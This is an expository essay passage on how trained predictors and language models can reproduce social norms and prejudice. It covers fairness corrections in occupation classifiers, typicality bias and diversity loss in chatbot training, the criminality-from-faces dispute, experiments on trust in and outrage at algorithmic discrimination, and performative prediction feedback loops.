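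3. They checked whether this correlation rose with the share of women in the occupation, using a second rank correlation across all 28.

In male-dominated occupations, the classifiers tended to give higher probabilities to women whose biographies sounded more masculine, and in female-dominated occupations to women whose biographies sounded more feminine. Without any correction for fairness, the correlation between this pattern and an occupation's gender balance was 0.80 for a classifier that counts words, 0.85 for one that uses word embeddings, and 0.46 for BERT, an early language model. These correlations measure how consistently the pattern holds across occupations, not how much a masculine-sounding biography helps any particular woman.

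The researchers then applied several standard methods for making a classifier treat women and men equally. The table gives the results for the word-embedding classifier. The "gap" summarises the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier recognised, and the "link to norms" is the correlation across occupations.

| Method | Gap between women and men | Link to norms | Link to norms, job-related words removed |
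|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for women and men | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Separate models for women and men | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reweighting the training data | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Retraining with adjusted penalties for errors | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Training so that the output does not reveal gender | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Separate thresholds are a form of post-processing, the adjustment of a model's outputs after training. They completely closed the gap between women and men but did not change the link to norms. Suppose that four women surgeons get scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, in order of how masculine their biographies sound, and that the classifier recognises anyone above 0.6. Lowering the threshold for women to 0.4 adds the third surgeon, which may be enough to equalise the rates for women and men. But the order of the four has not changed, and the woman with the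 most feminine biography is still left out. Rank correlation depends only on order, so no adjustment that preserves the order can change it. Post-processing is popular because it avoids the expense of retraining. Cheng and colleagues note that LinkedIn used it to rank job candidates on a service with more than 600 million users.

The method in the bottom row of the table had the weakest link to norms but the widest gap between women and men, so an audit of that gap alone would have ranked it last.

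Part of the link may arise because some gendered words are also relevant to the job. The norm scorer treated "computer" as slightly masculine, for example, but the word also helps a classifier identify software engineers. The researchers therefore built new norm scorers that used only words unrelated to the occupation. The right-hand column shows the results. The link became weaker but remained under separate thresholds, except for BERT, where it disappeared (correlations between −0.05 and 0.08). The evidence for this kind of conformism is therefore good for the simpler classifiers but weak for BERT, the only language model in the study and the type of model closest to what recruiters would use now.

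Most later tests on language models have not measured whether fitting a norm helps a person. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared women with men by giving models identical résumés with different names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) came closer in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six small models to act as recruiters and rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women got lower ratings when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. But the candidates' profiles were otherwise the same, and the explicit gender label was the main cause of the lower ratings, so the models were applying a stereotype about women in general. The experiment could not show whether an assertive woman would have done better than a quiet one.

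Some results do not look like a simple copy of past hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models on Japanese résumés, reports that earlier studies in Western settings had found a bias in favour of women. This may be because developers' later training reversed the older pattern for women as a group. Such a model could still rate women who fit a masculine norm above other women, and testing for this would require comparing women with one another, as Cheng and colleagues did.

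### Apples and people

A copy of past judgements is a good prediction only if future judgements resemble them. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti examines this assumption, starting with someone who has found seeds in every apple so far and expects to find them in the next one. Logic does not guarantee that the next apple will have seeds. The expectation depends on what philosophers call the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the world will not change drastically. Since the future could resemble the past in many ways, developers also have to choose which data, features and algorithm to use. Ratti thinks ethicists of machine learning have concentrated on these choices and neglected the assumption they depend on.

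Ratti finds the assumption harmless in genetics. Biologists have trained models on stretches of DNA that contain the point where a cell starts copying a gene, and then used the models to find more such points. DNA has no intentions for a model to overlook, but people do. His main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, based on what similar people did in the past. A court could instead consider whether the defendant regrets the crime, how sincere their plans are, or whether poverty led them to it. Ratti argues that judging people by the record of others like them denies them an open future. He thinks better data or a fairer measure of accuracy would not help, because he objects to treating a person's future as a prediction problem at all.

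This goes too far as an account of what a model assumes. A risk score of 60% is compatible with the defendant reforming, and 40% of people with that score will not reoffend if the score is calibrated. The model depends on the proportion who reform staying roughly the same, not on nobody reforming. Regret could also be one of its inputs if someone found a reliable way to record it. A judge who expects remorseful defendants to reoffend less is relying on past cases too. (A judge who thinks that remorse deserves leniency in itself is not making a prediction, and there Ratti's objection to framing the decision as one has more force.)

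The argument is stronger when a model predicts other people's approval. Managers could change their minds about quiet people, just as the assessors at St George's could have changed theirs about applicants. A firm that lets a model fitted to old decisions choose its managers is in effect assuming that such opinions will stay the same.

### Whether machine learning is conservative

The claim that machine learning is inherently conservative has brought similar worries to a wider audience. The writer Molly Sauter made the case in a 2017 essay for the magazine *Real Life*, and the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow took it up in 2020. Doctorow gives the example of a phone that has learned to suggest "darling" after "Hey" and still suggests it when the user is writing to end the relationship. In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, he argues that a firm that trains a hiring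 model on the résumés of people it hired before will go on hiring people who look just like them, now with "a veneer of empirical facewash".

His claim holds mathematically for that model because its target is past approval, but the firm could choose a different target. Suppose it trains the model to predict how well a candidate's team will perform after the promotion. If teams do equally well under quiet and assertive managers, the best predictor gives both kinds of candidate the same score, so minimising error no longer reproduces the managers' preference. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar change when they trained a model to predict a patient's number of chronic illnesses instead of the cost of their care.

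Changing the target still leaves problems. The firm can observe performance only for the people it promoted, and if managers held quiet candidates to a higher standard, the quiet people they promoted will be better on average than the others they promoted. Performance can also depend on the norm itself, because a team that expects an assertive boss may cooperate less with a quiet one. An accurate record will then show worse results for quiet managers.

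A firm that has adopted the 100-and-0 rule will also have no new quiet managers to learn from. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the general solution, which engineers call exploration. It means trying an action to learn how well it works, even when that requires passing up an option already known to be decent. The firm would promote some candidates whom the model ranks lower. The system would still learn from the past, but that past would include deliberate departures from custom. Sauter's claim is therefore true of a model trained to predict what people usually do or approve, but much less true of machine learning as a whole.

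### Typical answers in language models

The language models behind chatbots usually begin as the conservative kind. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and so learns what people typically write. Even this stage can reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) invented artificial languages, whose variety is known exactly, and trained 10,000 small models on each. Most of the models produced less varied text than the language they learned from, although some trained on very little data produced more varied text.

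Developers then train the model further, often on ratings of its answers by people. The target at this stage is approval, so the raters' tastes affect the result. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one of those tastes is for the familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things more when they have met them before or can take them in easily. Zhang and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the reward that an answer *y* to a question *x* receives:

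*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε

Here *r*_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability the pretrained model assigns to the answer, used to measure how typical it is, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward typical answers beyond their merit. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset, where raters had judged both answers equally correct and had also rated how helpful each one was. They got 0.57 when they measured typicality with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

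Further training normally aims for a high reward while limiting how far the model moves from its pretrained version. If β is the strength of that limit, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the first matters. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones. If a pretrained model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, a γ of 2 changes this to 69% and 31%, and a γ of 7 to 94% and 6%. As γ grows, the split approaches the 100 and 0 of the promotion example, but here the raters' mild preference causes it rather than a threshold.

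The estimate of α may overstate bias. Of two equally correct answers, the one with more ordinary phrasing is often clearer, so some of what the formula measures as typicality may be real merit. Typical text and social norms also coincide mainly on questions of value or manners, where the most predictable answer is often the conventional one.

Models can still produce the less typical answers that they rarely give. When asked repeatedly to name an American state, models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, this way of asking recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Most users, however, ask for one answer and get the typical one.

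Human raters are not the only cause of narrowing in language models' answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The researchers had each version answer every question 16 times, over 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models lost 62% of its original diversity when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million answers written by two other language models, and another 4% in the preference training that followed. A second line, which imitated answers from a wider range of models, lost 38% at that stage and 23% in preference training. The two lines ended with similar shares of their original diversity, 34% and 38%. Language models had judged some of the preference pairs, so the study is not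 a direct test of human taste, but it shows that much of the narrowing can happen before preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with a different result, in which imitation preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, until between 40% and 79% of a set of test questions got answers that all meant the same thing.

Some versions of Olmo 3 skipped both imitation and preference training and learned directly from rewards, for instance for solving a maths problem or writing code that runs. These versions kept 93% of the original diversity on average, but they solved only between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% and 80% for the two main lines.

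Losing variety is often an improvement, because some of the lost answers were wrong. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the narrowing remained when they looked only at correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the models had mostly dropped correct answers.

In the line that had imitated only two models, diversity fell most on questions without a single agreed answer and on questions that invite a popular mistake. It fell by 78% on a set of prompts about contested values and by 79% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, choosing the most frequent of a model's 16 answers made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception. On contested values, the answers became more alike, but the measure doesn't identify whose view they converged on. Karouzos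 and colleagues also warn that a model's answers could look uniform and still preserve the disagreements that matter most.

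## Whether people trust a prejudice more when it comes from a machine

A firm whose managers prefer assertive candidates can favour them without a model. The authority premise holds that people trust this preference more, or challenge it less, when a model presents it as a score. Experiments support the premise only in part, and some suggest the opposite. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes the common and plausible argument that bias in an algorithm is harder to challenge than bias in a person, because a judge may question a lawyer or a witness but is very unlikely to question a computer.

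People who call a machine objective may mean that its claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, that it leaves nothing to personal discretion, or that it applies the same rule to everyone. The program at St George's did not depend on an assessor's mood, and it applied one rule to every applicant, but the rule penalised non-European names. Any fixed scoring model must give two people with the same description *x* the same output *f*(*x*). Whether that output is true depends on what the labels recorded and on what someone takes the output to mean.

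Historians have described how people came to trust procedures because they left no room for personal judgement. Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. They can then defend a decision by showing that a calculation produced it, and Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which tightened its rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams while rival agencies and private companies attacked its choices. In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced a similar ideal in science, which they call mechanical objectivity. Many nineteenth-century makers of scientific atlases stopped drawing idealised specimens and turned to photographs and other procedures that kept their own judgement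 out of the images. They accepted blurs and blemishes that an artist would have corrected, even when this made the images less useful to students.

A predictor removes discretion only at the moment of use, and its training labels still reflect the discretion that assessors exercised in the past. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes computer scientists who answer complaints about prejudiced systems with the slogan "Algorithms Cannot Be Biased", meaning that an algorithm is a mathematical abstraction and cannot itself be prejudiced. This is true of a training procedure, which will fit whatever labels it gets, but not of the trained model, because particular people's judgements determined its internal numbers.

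### Reading criminality from faces

The best-known dispute about this kind of objectivity began in November 2016, when the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted a study of whether a computer can recognise criminals by their faces. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they counted as criminals, and trained four kinds of classifier to separate the two groups. The best was right 89.5% of the time. They wrote that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "absolutely no subjective baggages", by which they meant no emotions, tiredness or biases due to race, religion or politics.

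This is a roughly correct description of how the classifier works, but people supplied the labels. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose photographs the police had published, and a city police department provided the rest. A case study on the teaching website Calling Bullshit points to research, mostly American, showing that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If Chinese judges have a similar bias, the classifier may have learned which faces make a man more likely to be convicted. First impressions also affect lending. Chicago Booth's *why reading faces is dangerous game* reports that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates.

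Wu and Zhang's own results fit this explanation. They built seven composite faces from the photographs, four from the criminals and three from the others, and asked 50 Chinese students which looked more criminal. The students' intuitions appeared to agree with the labels. This could mean the students can detect criminals, but we would also expect it if students and judges share the same prejudices about faces.

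Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, is old and discredited. In a 2017 essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, the machine-learning researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov argued that models of this kind revive it. They described the effect as "laundering" human prejudice, so that it appears objectively justified. (Ceglowski had made the same comparison the year before, and McGill University has since published an article that uses the word for models trained on photographs of convicts.) With faces, a judge's impression of a defendant would influence the verdict, the verdict would become the label "criminal", and the classifier would learn which features go with that label. Its output would then look like a measurement of the face and contain no trace of the judge, so nobody could question him about the impression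 it repeats.

In their reply, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang accepted that treating a conviction as the truth had been "a serious oversight". They maintained that if the labels were free of human bias, nobody could deny that automated inference is more objective than human judgement. They may be right about that, but their critics had objected that the labels were biased. Wu and Zhang also opposed any practical use of their classifier. They calculated that, at a crime rate of 0.36%, a man it labels criminal has only a 4.39% chance of being one. Someone who hears only that the classifier is "89% accurate" could easily believe that such a man is probably a criminal.

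Wu and Zhang also reported a "law of normality", according to which the faces of non-criminals resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do. If true, this would make an unusual face evidence of crime, which is a crude form of conformism. But the difference may come from the photographs. The criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the non-criminals' pictures came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which want their staff to look good. Wu and Zhang could not adjust for social class either, and they expected the accuracy to fall if someone did.

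They had tried to rule out a fluke by retraining on the same faces with random labels, and accuracy dropped to 48%. This shows that the original labels went with some real difference between the two sets of pictures, but not that the men's characters differed. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* notes that these algorithms are good at detecting subtle differences between any two sets of images. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the high accuracies across this line of research, which had by then reached 97%, to differences of this sort.

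The case therefore illustrates laundering well, but it is a poor example of a predictor trained on accurate data. A closer match is a model that predicts how trustworthy a face will look to people. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) criticises one such model, which other researchers had applied to portraits, and argues that it systematizes people's bias even if it reflects only their perceptions. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) want lawmakers to ban all software that infers character, abilities or future conduct from a person's body. Their argument doesn't depend only on the premise that machines give prejudice more authority, since they consider such inferences baseless and unjust in any case.

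### Less anger at the same discrimination

*Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people were less likely to see a disparity as biased when an algorithm produced it than when a person did, because they expected an algorithm to apply the same rules to everybody. But the admissions program at St George's applied the same rules to every applicant and still discriminated, because those rules marked down women and people with non-European names.

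*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with almost 4,000 participants. In a typical study, people read about a technology company that got many applications from women but hired almost none of them. An audit had found that the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did this screening and the others read that an algorithm did, with everything else the same.

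The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human | *d* | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener is objective | 51 | 25 | 1.04 | 230 |
| The screener is prejudiced | 54 | 72 | 0.69 | 230 |
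| The screener discriminated | 80 | 89 | 0.41 | 230 |
| "I am outraged" and similar statements | 61 | 73 | 0.42 | 770 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 | 225 |

The biggest difference is in objectivity. The researchers measured it by asking whether the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions, so the answers mostly concern whether the screener used its own judgment. Participants weren't asked whether the women deserved their low ratings. They had noticed the discrimination, since they gave the algorithm 80 out of 100 for having discriminated. But they were less inclined to attribute it to prejudice, and in the researchers' statistical analysis this accounted for the lower outrage.

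The result has held up fairly well. Five further experiments, on race, age and gender, found less outrage at algorithms, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample, the difference was clear among men and borderline among women.

Being less angry at an algorithm may be reasonable, since anger is partly a response to motives and a screening program does not dislike women. But people can look for a motive in whoever made the program. In another study, with 783 participants, average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 when its programmers worked for a company known for its hostility to women, and fell to 4.96 when they worked for an egalitarian company founded by women. The developers of a predictor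 trained on accurate data need not share the prejudice in its labels, so a well-meaning team may provoke the least anger even when its predictor reproduces other people's prejudice.

The result on liability is also limited. Bigman and colleagues asked only men, and they asked about intentional discrimination, telling participants that the law requires proof of intent. Participants who found a company less liable when an algorithm did the screening may simply have been applying that requirement.

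Lower outrage did not always mean weaker opposition. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who read about an algorithm were less outraged, but they did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the company to apologise, hold an internal audit and try to hire more women. The gap in outrage was widest among those who said they knew most about AI, so ignorance of the technology does not explain it. In a study of attitudes to the company itself, participants disliked the use of an algorithm even before they heard about any discrimination. After they heard, their outrage was 65 at the company with the algorithm and 60 at the company with the specialist, which was not a significant difference.

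The same study asked whether men are statistically better at mathematics than women. Agreement was about 20 out of 100 in both groups, so the algorithm's low ratings of women had not made the stereotype more believable. But this was only one question about one stereotype, and Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that an algorithm's involvement made people more willing to endorse stereotypes. The evidence that people object less to discrimination by a machine is stronger than the evidence that they come to share the prejudice.

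### Following a biased adviser

Professionals who use a predictor have to act on its advice rather than just read about it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had done as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

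About a third of the professionals chose without a model's help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice.

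Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms. The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when unaided, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. A small influence on each decision was enough to reverse the bias, so a predictor can spread a prejudice even among people who mostly ignore its advice. However, the experiment can't show that a machine has special authority, because no group received the same advice from a human colleague. Participants may also have had other motives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

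### When people judge the machine more harshly

Many studies have tested whether people prefer advice from humans or from algorithms, and they have found both preferences. Psychologists use "algorithm appreciation" to mean a preference for the algorithm's advice, and "algorithm aversion" to mean a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reviews this work and reports that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective, and less with detecting humour or planning a wedding. People also tend to react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to a human's.

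Mok and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest evidence against the authority premise. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants. For each applicant, participants saw a prediction of whether the person would repay, judged how likely it was to be right, and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had. Four of the ten predictions wrongly expected a good borrower to default. Those four borrowers were two men and two women in one version of the experiment and all women in the other, where every woman who repaid had been wrongly predicted to default.

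Although the predictions were identical, participants judged the model's to be less fair (*d* = 0.33), less accurate (0.27) and harder to understand (0.41) than the analyst's. They were also less willing to let their own bank use the model (0.53). Ratings of the model and the analyst were almost the same before the first wrong prediction, and both fell after it. In the version where all the errors concerned women, ratings of the model fell much further than ratings of the analyst. In the other version, the difference between the two was not significant. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

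Their written comments follow the same pattern, although the numbers are small. Among the comments that the researchers could classify, people called the model unfair in 8 of 34 comments about it, and called the analyst unfair in 4 of 44. Two people praised the analyst as fair after seeing the analyst misjudge every creditworthy woman.

### What might reconcile the findings

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at discrimination that an audit had already established, and anger depends heavily on the motives of whoever discriminated. Mok and colleagues measured how good and how fair a set of predictions seemed, which depends less on the motives of whoever made them. Someone can be less angry at an algorithm than at a bigoted colleague and also less willing to keep using it.

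How people learn about the bias probably matters as well. Participants in the loan experiment saw it happen and turned against the model. The hiring and lending professionals were only warned that their model might lead them to discriminate, and they gave its advice as much weight as fair advice. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that seeing an error works better than a warning, but that would fit the older finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail.

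If people turn against a model when they see its errors, they have less reason to turn against one trained on accurate data about a prejudice. Participants in the loan experiment could see the model's errors because applicants' later repayment contradicted its predictions. When a model predicts which candidates managers will approve of, or which hairstyles people will call professional, the prejudice is part of the recorded answer, so it never appears as an error. The closest comparison in the loan experiment is the period before the model's first mistake, when participants trusted it about as much as the analyst. That result doesn't support the idea that machines start with extra authority, but users who never see their model fail would have no occasion to lose their initial trust.

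### Moral advice from chatbots

Most of these experiments concern programs that produce only a rating or a prediction. A chatbot also gives explanations in ordinary language, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. If people trust chatbots on moral questions, it is probably for some reason other than the consistency that makes a scoring program look objective.

People may trust a machine more because it gives arguments. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 people in Russia, who answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. A second group joined a video call with six people who worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer. The remaining participants heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an independent AI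 system, but a researcher was playing recordings. Some heard only an answer, while others also heard a sentence or two of justification, for example that one option would preserve more lives. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers chose answers that most people would not normally give.

The voice had much less influence than the six people when it gave no reasons (*d* = 0.83). When it gave reasons, participants went along with it about as much as with the group, and the difference was not significant. Participants who heard reasons also seem to have meant what they said, since 2.6% of the answers they spoke aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 56% in the video calls. Venerina and colleagues suggest that reasoning from an AI may change attitudes more deeply than social pressure does, though they did not check whether the changes lasted.

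The interviews afterwards suggest why the reasons mattered. Participants who had heard only answers described a "soulless machine" or supposed its training was incomplete. Among those who had heard reasons, one said the AI probably had "all these moral norms uploaded into him", and another agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. But the six people on the call never gave reasons, and participants might have found the same arguments just as convincing from a person.

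Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel and co-authors, in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them. A chatbot's human manner could make its users more suspicious. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm as having tastes and opinions like a person's, participants thought it more prejudiced than when it was described as a calculating tool (60 against 46 out of 100), but their outrage was 52 in both cases. The researchers think the greater perceived prejudice didn't increase outrage because people are also quicker to trust and forgive a machine that seems human.

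Someone who asks a chatbot whether a hairstyle looks professional will usually get reasons with the answer, and no later event will prove the answer wrong. The experiments suggest that a prejudice can easily go unchallenged under these conditions. To find out whether people trust the answer more because it comes from a machine, researchers would have to give other people the same answer and reasons from a human.

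## How predictions feed back into beliefs and later data

The feedback premise is that a predictor's outputs affect its later data, which makes a prejudice or norm last longer. This could happen through behaviour, if a prediction changes how people are treated and that treatment changes what they do until the prediction fits them. It could also happen through belief, if people who see the outputs come to share the view behind them and then supply the judgements used as later data. Theory on the behavioural loop is well developed, but most of the experiments are about belief.

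### Expectations that make themselves true

Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His opening example is a sound bank that fails because a false rumour of its failure sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, as Biggs (2011) notes in a later survey. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Black workers who could not get union jobs then had good reason to take strikers' places. An accurate count of strikebreakers would have seemed to justify the exclusion.

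Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires a belief that is false at the start. A predictor trained on accurate data can become part of the process later, after the belief has come true.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how such a belief can sustain itself in a model where two groups of workers start out identical.

1. Each worker decides whether to pay for training. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.
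2. An employer cannot see who has trained. The employer sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result.
3. The employer combines the result with a belief about how many people in that group have trained, and promotes those who seem likely enough to be qualified. The lower the belief, the better the result a worker needs.
4. Workers foresee this standard, and train only if the improved chance of promotion is worth the cost.

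Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to have trained, and *s*(π) the test score they then require. *F*_q and *F*_u are the chances that a trained and an untrained worker score below it, *w* is what promotion is worth to a worker, and *G*(*c*) is the share of the group who could train for *c* or less. The belief confirms itself when

π = *G*(*w* × [*F*_u(*s*(π)) − *F*_q(*s*(π))])

More than one value of π can satisfy this equation, so employers can expect more of one group than of the other and be right about both.

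In a hypothetical example, trained workers clearly pass the test 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 40% of the time and otherwise fail. Promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, and employers promote anyone who is more likely than not to have trained. In both groups, 70% of workers could train for less than $6,000, including 30% who could train for less than $4,000.

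| | Group expected to train | Group not expected to train |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief about the share who have trained | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained | 78% | 39% |
| What employers do with unclear results | Promote | Refuse |
| Promotion chance with and without training | 100% and 40% | 40% and 0% |
| What training is worth to the worker | $6,000 | $4,000 |
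| Share who actually train | 70% | 30% |

A predictor trained on this labour market would reproduce the 70% and 30% without error, and retraining it would change nothing. Exploration, which can reveal that quiet managers were good all along, would not help much here. An employer who promoted a few workers from the second group despite unclear results would find that only 39% of them had trained, as expected. The low expectation would become wrong only if enough employers changed their standard for long enough that workers in the group began to count on the new one.

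Coate and Loury also found that a legal requirement to promote both groups at the same rate would break the pattern under some conditions. In other cases, employers meet the requirement by lowering the standard for the group they think less of, whose members then have less reason to train because they expect promotion anyway. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) set up small labour markets in a laboratory and paid firms a subsidy for hiring workers from the group that suffered discrimination. The subsidy almost eliminated discrimination, but discrimination returned to its earlier level after the subsidy ended, partly because the firms' beliefs had hardly changed. Only long-lasting subsidies had somewhat longer effects.

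The employers in the model keep the low expectation going without a computer, so the model explains how accurate data can contain the effects of a prejudice, but not why a predictor would make the prejudice last longer than employers would.

### Models that are accurate because people use them

A predictor can also create part of the pattern it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank thinks an applicant may default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

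One of their examples, adapted here to loans, shows what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and that 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay if the bank used no model. The bank gives better terms to people with scores above 50% and worse terms to those below. Each percentage point above 50% raises a person's chance of repaying by 0.3 percentage points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount.

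The first model is trained on old records and gives the two groups scores of 60% and 40%. Once the bank acts on these scores, repayment rates become 63% and 37%. A model retrained on the new records predicts those rates, and repayment moves to 63.9% and 36.1%. With further retraining, the rates settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%. If μ is the original distance from 50% and ε is the strength of the model's influence, the final distance is μ/(1 − ε), which here is 0.1/0.7.

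Perdomo and colleagues call the final model performatively stable, meaning it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. An auditor who compared its scores with later repayment would find them correct. But the gap between the groups is now 28.6 percentage points instead of 20, and the extra 8.6 points exist only because the bank uses the model.

Another model can have lower error than a stable one. In this example, the model with the lowest squared error on the data its use produces would give scores of 75% and 25%, although repayment would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. Both scores are wrong, but they push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes repayment easier to predict. A bank that only minimized error after deployment would therefore choose this model and widen the gap further.

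Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is suitable and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge when these conditions don't hold.

Feedback can also make a prediction false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge, and the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the return. The other predicts that a patient is likely to die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, so the patient dies. The models could be equally accurate at first, but their predictions turn out differently because staff respond to them differently.

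The same holds for predictions about groups. An employer who learns that people from a poor district rarely have a certain skill could pay to train them or stop interviewing them. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, describe the harmful response in criminal justice. When courts punish members of a community more harshly because of a correct statistic about reoffending, they reduce that community's chances of work, which leads to more reoffending.

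### How copying last year's opinion slows change

In the loan example, the model widened the gap between two groups. A model can also prolong a prejudice without amplifying it, by repeating an opinion while people are changing their minds about it.

Suppose a society is moving from an old norm to a new one, for instance about which hairstyles look professional. Each year, average opinion moves 10% of the remaining distance toward the new norm. If *d*ₜ is the remaining distance in year *t*, then *d*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*d*ₜ, and opinion covers half the original distance in about 6.6 years.

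Now suppose that half of all judgements come from people who copy a model trained on last year's average opinion. The other half come from people who judge for themselves and move 10% closer to the new norm, as before. Then

*d*ₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × 0.9*d*ₜ + 0.5 × *d*ₜ = 0.95*d*ₜ

Opinion now moves only 5% of the remaining distance each year, so it takes about 13.5 years to get halfway. After ten years, 60% of the distance remains instead of 35%, even though the model's output has exactly matched the previous year's average every time and so has not amplified anything.

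The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them has very different effects.

| Assumption | Years to cover half the distance |
|---|---|
| No model | 6.6 |
| Half of judgements copy the model | 13.5 |
| Nine tenths of judgements copy the model | 69 |
| Half copy, but developers leave copied judgements out of the training data | 10.1 |
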